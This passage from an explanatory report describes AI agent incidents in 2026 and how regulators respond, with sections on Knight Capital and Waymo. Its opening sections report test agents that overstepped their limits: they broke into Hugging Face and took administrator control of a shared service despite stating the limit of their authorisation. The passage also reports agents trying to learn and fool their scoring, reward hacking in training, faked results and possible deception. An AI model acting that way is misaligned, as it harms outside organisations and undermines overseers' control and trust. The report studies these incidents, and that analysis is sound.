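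Impossible exercises seem to have started it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises mentioned on the board. An exercise that no model had ever solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned there as one that a model had solved. This is what the simplified model above predicts when *p* is zero. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

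The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings without using the intended flaw. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the test's scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could try to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

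OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions. METR's own figures suggest that both motives were present. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% were classified as mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

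The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them recognised the limits of their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in anyway. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another carried on but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this evidence, the agents knowingly overstepped their authority, in that they stated the limit in their reasoning before crossing it, but they showed no sign of trying to cause damage.

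OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

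#### Six weeks of warnings

The speed of the attack supports Wiener's view, but the events of the weeks before it do not. By 26 May agents in training had used the shared service to get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages and probing the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The people in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

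Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. Nobody could have followed 17,600 actions one by one over a weekend, but OpenAI had already had more than six weeks to stop the tests or isolate them properly. Officials in the Robodebt case also had the relevant facts long before they acted.

### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

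OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another frontier developer, to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had run the tests without the monitoring and filters it uses for its public products.

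The earliest incident dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. Two of the three victims had not noticed either, Chan Ho-Him (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

These cases fit the theory less well than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. If a model attacks a real company after its operator has told it that the company is fictional, it has been misinformed and has not necessarily disregarded a limit. The organisations still suffered an intrusion. An agent can therefore exceed its authority simply because the people in charge are wrong about where it is running.

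The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own within days of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that it had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the agents' attempts against real people and organisations were unsuccessful and caused no known harm.

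AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cyber Daily. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, about three days after the problem started, and began investigating within an hour.

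About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, while AISI's figure comes from one evaluation that deliberately allowed internet access. Neither rate estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

It is less clear what counts as unauthorised at AISI than at OpenAI. ExploitGym's instructions restricted agents to one flaw in one program, but AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they must not do online, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the institute's technical report. A human tester would have known without being told that strangers were off limits. People who hold this view see that as the difficulty, because nobody can write down everything a sensible person would take for granted. AISI also reported "signs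 of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*) and said it had not expected anything so severe.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Many headlines in the summer of 2026 described the agents as having gone rogue. DeBardeleben objects that the phrase misplaces accountability. OpenAI told the agents to attempt advanced attacks, weakened their tendency to refuse and relied on a barrier that failed. On this account, the agents kept pursuing the objective they were given, and the useful question is how success in a test came to give them power over another company's computers. Calling a model rogue suggests that the solution is a better-behaved model, but the organisation also needs to control the conditions in which the model acts.

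Samuel made much the same point to Wiener in 1960, and he was right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the exercises, the safeguards and the moment to restart. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, made the legal version of the point to a congressional panel, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Anthropic seems to accept this for its own incidents. An outside partner had misconfigured the environment, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

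DeBardeleben's account is less convincing as a description of what happened. The agents' instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that anything else would fail, but they spent days looking for ways round that rule. METR also found agents that gave up their own chance of completing an exercise to collect information for the others, which is hard to describe as sticking to the assigned objective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI has an interest in describing them that way, but METR's transcripts support the description.

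The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI can be fully responsible for an attack it did not order, as an employer can be for what an employee does. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the failure was one of alignment as much as security. Chan and colleagues had said three years earlier that recognising a system's agency does not make people less responsible.

Another criticism is that most of the evidence comes from artificial conditions. Apart from the eggs and Lemkin's database, the cases above arose in tests or training, usually with safeguards switched off and the models asked to attack something. Nobody died, and the known harm consists of stolen data, exposed credentials and the cost of cleaning up. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* warns that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a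 pattern across the industry, but adds that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged the incidents to advertise their products. That is hard to reconcile with the order of events at Hugging Face, which reported a crime before anyone outside OpenAI could have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and apparently before OpenAI itself knew.

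OpenAI's experiments support the point about artificial conditions. When the company repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These are preliminary results from the company with the most to gain from them, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated them.

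Even with effective safeguards, a small rate of overstepping can produce many incidents once millions of people use agents. If agents overstep their limits in 5% of test runs and safeguards cut this to 0.05%, a million comparable runs would still produce 500 cases. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, since few customers set their agents impossible hacking exercises, but the published tests do not measure it.

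People who hold this view also reply that a test was supposed to be the safest place for these systems to fail. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and had not agreed to any of its risks. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, so a weakness that appears only under those conditions still matters to outsiders.

They also point to other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. ITWeb describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key online while trying to obtain another team's work, and reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. Leaked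 images are a more ordinary harm than a break-in, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond hacking exercises.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one before something worse. The evidence for calling it a major warning is solid, because hundreds of agents that nobody had told to cooperate organised themselves, against their instructions, and broke into a real company. The forecast of something worse assumes that agents' abilities will grow faster than the means of containing them. One summer's incidents are not enough to establish whether that is true, particularly as OpenAI could have prevented the largest by acting on what its staff had already seen. In the short term, the incidents led both companies to pause some of their work and several public authorities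 to open investigations.

Outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI for what they know about the most serious case. The company set the dates that METR's inquiry covered, agreed its seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read transcripts too long for people to read, and they caught it interpreting the agents' behaviour too charitably. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing such terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that American accident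 investigators have after a plane crash. METR was pleased with OpenAI's cooperation, but it now wants outside experts to be able to run the models and examine the training data after the worst incidents.

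## The view that existing law and regulators are enough

Banks, hospitals, airlines and shops already have regulators, most of them older than modern AI. People who think existing law is enough want these regulators to apply their current rules to whoever builds or uses an AI system in their sector. A lender that refuses loans unlawfully breaks the same law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Robodebt also broke an existing law, and it ended after claimants used that law in court.

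### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their category of normal technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they think people can control AI systems with the methods they have used for other powerful tools, and they expect AI's effects to depend on how institutions adopt it. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, without assigning probabilities to it, and try to make predictions that would help test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

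Much of the argument depends on AI being adopted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as a large language model, from the products people build with it and from the slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program from Epic, a medical records company, that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One flaw was that it had learned from records showing whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to respond. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

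Consumers seem cautious too. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on ordinary safety engineering to control AI systems, with tools such as audits, monitoring, permissions limited to what a task needs, fail-safes that put a faulty system into a harmless state, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. A circuit breaker also offers an answer to Wiener's worry about machines too fast to interrupt, because it works without waiting for a person.

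They prefer resilience to prevention as the main defence against catastrophe. Resilience means limiting damage and recovering quickly, whoever caused it. Prevention, in this debate, usually means stopping dangerous models from spreading, for example by restricting what companies may release. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, partly because such measures would concentrate control of the technology. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 gives this argument some support, since its staff had to use an open-weight model to analyse the attack.

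A 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answers a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on releasing models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe ways to improve resilience without such restrictions, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in them. That reluctance is a problem for their position, because a government that neither restricts a dangerous model nor pays for defences against it leaves the public without either protection.

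These arguments do not oppose all regulation. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The sequel appeared before the attack on Hugging Face. Much about that attack looks ordinary, because OpenAI relied on a barrier that failed and its staff saw alerts without understanding them. An August commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), uses the phrase "normal accident", which the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous in 1984. Perrow used it for accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and too quickly for operators to intervene. The phrase is less comforting than it sounds, because Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in these systems and warned that extra safety devices could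 cause new ones.

The attack is harder to reconcile with the argument from slow diffusion. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Customers can delay the harm from a product by adopting it cautiously, but that could not protect Hugging Face because the harm came from a test.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Finance is a good place to test the claim that ordinary rules can control fast software, because financial regulators have had to control it for years. Their best-known failure involved Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

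Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It was conventional automation that did not learn from data. An old function in it, called Power Peg, also sent child orders, and a counter stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

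On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

At about 8.01 am on 1 August, an internal system began emailing Knight's staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, orders carrying the reused signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete.

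In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

Knight ended up with US$3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another US$3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than US$460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved the market. Thirty-seven stocks rose or fell by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

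Knight's account that collected the stray trades had a cap of US$2 million, but Knight had not connected the cap to any automatic control. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about US$2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the cap could have halted their growth within a second or so. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

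### What a broker must check before an order reaches the market

When Knight's router failed, American law already required an automatic stop. The SEC had adopted its *market access rule* in November 2010, and all of it had been in force for eight months. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the rule to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange. The broker must have controls that reject certain orders before they enter the market. It must also restrict access to people and accounts it has approved, and make sure surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades.

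The capital check can be written as a single inequality. Let *E* be the value of what the firm already holds plus the orders it has sent but not yet completed, *v* the value of the next order, and *T* the firm's limit. The system must reject the order if

*E* + *v* > *T*.

Suppose the limit is US$100 million, and the firm holds US$97 million of shares and has US$2 million of orders outstanding. An order for US$500,000 goes through and brings the total to US$99.5 million. If the next order is for US$1 million, the system rejects it. The SEC criticised Knight because its position limits ignored outstanding orders. Leaving them out makes *E* too small when a program is sending orders very quickly.

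| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a set credit or capital limit | Limits that nobody had linked to the order system |
| Reject duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size | Checks before orders reached the router, but too few on what left it |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
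| Review at least once a year whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a fault in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The rule applies however an order originates, so orders caused by a trader's slip, a forgotten routine or an AI agent's decision must all pass the same check. It requires this check to run automatically at the last point before the market and makes the chief executive answer for it. A person doesn't have to approve each order, which nobody could do 1,500 times a second. The broker must control the check directly. It may contract out some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.

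The SEC (2013) announced a US$12 million penalty against Knight on 16 October 2013, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Supporters of existing law can point out that the SEC needed no new statute on algorithms in this case and settled it in under 15 months. The SEC also identified cheap precautions, such as having a second person check the installation, that could have prevented the loss.

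The case also shows that a good rule may achieve little before an accident. Knight's compliance department had examined the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly US$7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send wrong orders. The chief executive believed he was certifying that the controls complied with the rule, and so did the eight senior employees who reported to him on the controls.

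The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost, so a broker's strongest reason to install the check is to protect its own money. Many organisations that use AI systems have no such reason. Robodebt's errors cost recipients money and, until the courts intervened, brought money in for the government. Finance also has an unusually convenient place for a control, because orders can reach an exchange only through a broker with access to it. An agent with an internet connection can reach millions of services, and no single gatekeeper controls its access to all of them.

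### How British regulators apply existing law to AI agents

Britain has left AI systems to its existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 of them, including the regulators of schools, water companies, medicines and legal services (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). Four regulators have done most of the work on AI agents: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

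On 30 October 2026 the regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents, which shop, pay and deal with businesses for their users. Lewis Silkin quotes them as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". They told businesses to consider how users authorise an agent's actions, who is responsible for those actions and how users can get redress. On the same day the CMA updated its guidance on agents that serve customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the CMA's position that buying an agent from a supplier does not transfer responsibility for what it does. In the benefits office example, this means the deployer cannot refer the household to the provider.

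The DRCF followed this with a letter to ministers on 16 November. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect companies to approach them early, meet all applicable requirements before launch and check later changes to the product against the same requirements. Later changes matter because they can alter how the law classifies an agent. For example, if an assistant that explains household spending starts recommending loans, its provider might need authorisation as a credit broker.

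In finance, the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reports that firms must be able to show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work under stress. They must also prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them, and decide whether to accept a payment an agent ordered. Officials find this approach natural, according to a November speech by Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, because companies have always delegated work to people whose interests differed from their own. He argued that the usual remedies are governance, transparency and accountability.

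A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October gives some evidence of how far this delegation has gone. Of 196 financial firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Financial firms seem to have adopted agents quickly but been slow to give them independence, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. However, the firms were reporting on themselves and do not represent the whole sector.

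The same survey also gives reason to doubt how well firms understand the AI systems they buy. Other companies supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly important. For such systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Checks on data risks before deployment were also more common than monitoring afterwards. A senior manager may therefore be fully responsible in law for a system while knowing little more about it than Knight's chief executive knew about the router.

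Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. Muse can send emails, fill in forms and book travel, and companies including Sainsbury's and easyJet had signed up to work with it. Before the launch, Meta changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the new terms were fairer, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says will let the regulator scrutinise the product as it develops.

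The changes to the terms show that a regulator can influence a large company before anyone complains. The CMA had some bargaining power because it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. But Cardell said the CMA now needed to examine how Muse "actually works in practice". Contract terms are easier to check in advance than an agent's behaviour, and the public got Muse before the CMA had finished examining what it does.

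### Agents that cross sectors

Sector regulation works best when a product belongs to a single sector. A general-purpose agent asked to arrange a holiday might read the customer's emails to find suitable dates, compare offers, buy travel insurance and pay. The ICO would be concerned with the emails, the CMA with the comparison, and the FCA with the insurance and payment. If the agent buys the wrong policy because it misread an email, the customer may not know which regulator to approach. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes a similar case from the DRCF's March 2026 paper on agents, in which one retail assistant raises issues for all four DRCF regulators.

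The FCA responds by looking at what an agent does, regardless of how its maker describes itself. A technology company whose agent arranges loans or makes payments may need authorisation like any other firm. However, Parliament sets the boundary of regulation, and that boundary leaves gaps. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that tools giving general financial information, rather than individual recommendations, fall outside regulation. He did not ask for new powers, but he accepted that the boundary might eventually have to move and said this was a question for society and Parliament.

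Consumer and data protection law fill part of the gap because they apply across sectors. The ICO, for instance, expects any organisation that develops or deploys an agent to comply with data protection law. But William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, acknowledges in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that agents raise some new legal questions, such as how to keep data secure when an agent's permissions keep changing. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, months after Muse's launch.

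The March paper shows how hard it is to keep up. The DRCF graded agents on five levels. The top two, for agents that start and coordinate long tasks with minimal approval, were then largely theoretical, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Less than four months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that nobody had approved. The DRCF was describing products in use, so it was not exactly wrong, but the agents that caused July's harm were not yet products. According to the Mondaq article, the paper also treats existing frameworks as adequate even though it describes harms that seem different in kind from those the frameworks were meant for. In simulations, agents had stolen credentials and colluded to fix prices.

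Other governments are less confident that their present rules are enough. Ministers and officials from the EU, Indonesia, Germany, Argentina and Spain discussed AI at an OECD consumer policy forum in Paris in late 2026. According to GALA's *Notebook From Paris* (2026), a main theme was that governments are not fully prepared for the harm AI could cause, and the panel talked about both new, targeted rules and better enforcement.

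British regulators hope to learn of problems earlier. In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. She called near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory and a national security priority. A near-miss is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.

Such reports are useful because a single firm may see too few near-misses to recognise a pattern. If 100 banks use the same agent and each has one near-miss every two years, each bank will probably dismiss its own as a fluke. A regulator that receives all the reports will see about one a week. It could then warn the other banks and press the supplier to fix the agent before any customer loses money.

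The duty falls on the firms that the FCA regulates, which may not include the developer of the model they all use. If a British bank noticed its own agents probing its network, as OpenAI did two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it would probably have to tell the FCA under the extended rules. A developer testing an unreleased model, with no financial customers involved, would not have to.

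## The view that alarm and new rules do more harm

A duty to report near-misses costs a bank money even in a year when nothing goes wrong, and a rule that holds back a useful product harms the people who would have used it. Some politicians, business groups and think tanks believe that, for AI, such rules would do more harm than they prevent. They mostly want regulators to show restraint, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to use the powers they already have.

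JD Vance, the American vice-president, argued against excessive regulation of AI when he addressed other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", and avoiding such regulation was one of his four priorities. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also quotes his assurance that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

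President Trump went further in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes posts in which he called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But later that month he signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with six technology companies. The posts are assertions, so the case for this view rests on the fuller arguments other people have made about delay, the cost of compliance, conflicting state laws and China.

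### What delay costs

If an AI system does a dangerous job more safely than people do, keeping it out of use also leads to injuries. Nobody can tell which people the system would have protected, but those hurt by a faulty system can be identified and can sue. A regulator who fears blame will therefore tend to wait too long before allowing it.

The cost is easy to write down for driving. Let *h* be the number of injury crashes human drivers have per million miles, *a* the number the AI system has, and *M* the millions of miles it would drive in a year. A delay of *D* years then causes

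(*h* − *a*) × *M* × *D*

extra injury crashes. If the system is worse than people, the result is negative and the delay prevents injuries. Everything depends on knowing *h* and *a*.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, applies similar reasoning to official reviews of AI models before release. At a hearing in May 2025 he said America leads Europe in technology because it regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, and he warned against European-style approval. That history is weak evidence about the effect of rules, because Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls the alternative "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try a new technology without first proving it safe. Because this policy leaves any harm to be dealt with afterwards,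 it needs somebody who will take responsibility for that harm.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are this side's best example. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service and has published enough data for others to check its crash rate.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state mileage figures for the same places, types of road and types of vehicle.

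Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with a serious injury or with an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% rarer. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in a small number of crashes, ran from 87% to 99%. Crashes with an airbag deployment at junctions were 91% rarer (interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, had found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has not shrunk as the mileage has grown.

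Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, which comes to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 95%.

These percentages imply about 182 injury crashes and three serious ones. If the human benchmark is exact, a standard calculation for rare events gives intervals of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

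The number of injuries avoided depends heavily on where the cars drive.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Avoided per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 5.63 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 2.73 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 1.63 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.39 |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, but the human rate varies more than threefold. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and about 59% of the avoided crashes. A city with safer human drivers would gain less from the same cars.

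Based on the overall figures, a rule that kept Waymo from driving 100 million miles in one year would lead to about 310 extra injury crashes. If the company used that year to make its cars perfect, they would then avoid the remaining 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, but at 100 million miles a year they would need more than four and a half years to make up for the delay. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that modelled deployment and concluded that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

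#### What the comparison leaves out

The benchmark corrects for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage falls to about 74%.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers in recent models. This comparison addresses old cars better than drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk.

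Other omissions matter more. The benchmark excludes freeways (motorways), and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's total distance.

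In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo restated the 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" spared an injury and called the figure unequivocal. The estimate assumes that a human would otherwise have driven all those miles. But some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between customers. The number of people spared is therefore less certain than the crash rate. Waymo's cars probably still reduced injuries overall, since human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile.

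The data also covers only one company. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes, researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had more crashes per million miles than Waymo in early driverless operations in San Francisco.

### School buses and construction zones

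A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury rate. Schools recorded 19 such violations by Waymo's cars in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their software.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it was investigating whether that correction had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently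 of NHTSA, has its own inquiry into the school bus incidents.

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble on freeways. The company began driverless service on California's freeways in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles during the pause. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

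California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said the incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

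These incidents do not contradict the injury figures, which cover other roads and count only crashes. Human drivers pass school buses too, and a list of violations cannot show who does it more without the miles driven. But the incidents do show a risk that does not show up in an average: every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a fault in how it treats a school bus can appear in several cities at once. Two recalls failed to prevent further incidents.

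The DMV's ban also shows that a regulator can be careful without giving up most of the benefit. It stopped the freeway driving, for which there is no published comparison with human drivers, and let Waymo keep driving on the streets where its record is good.

### Cruise and the cost of withholding information

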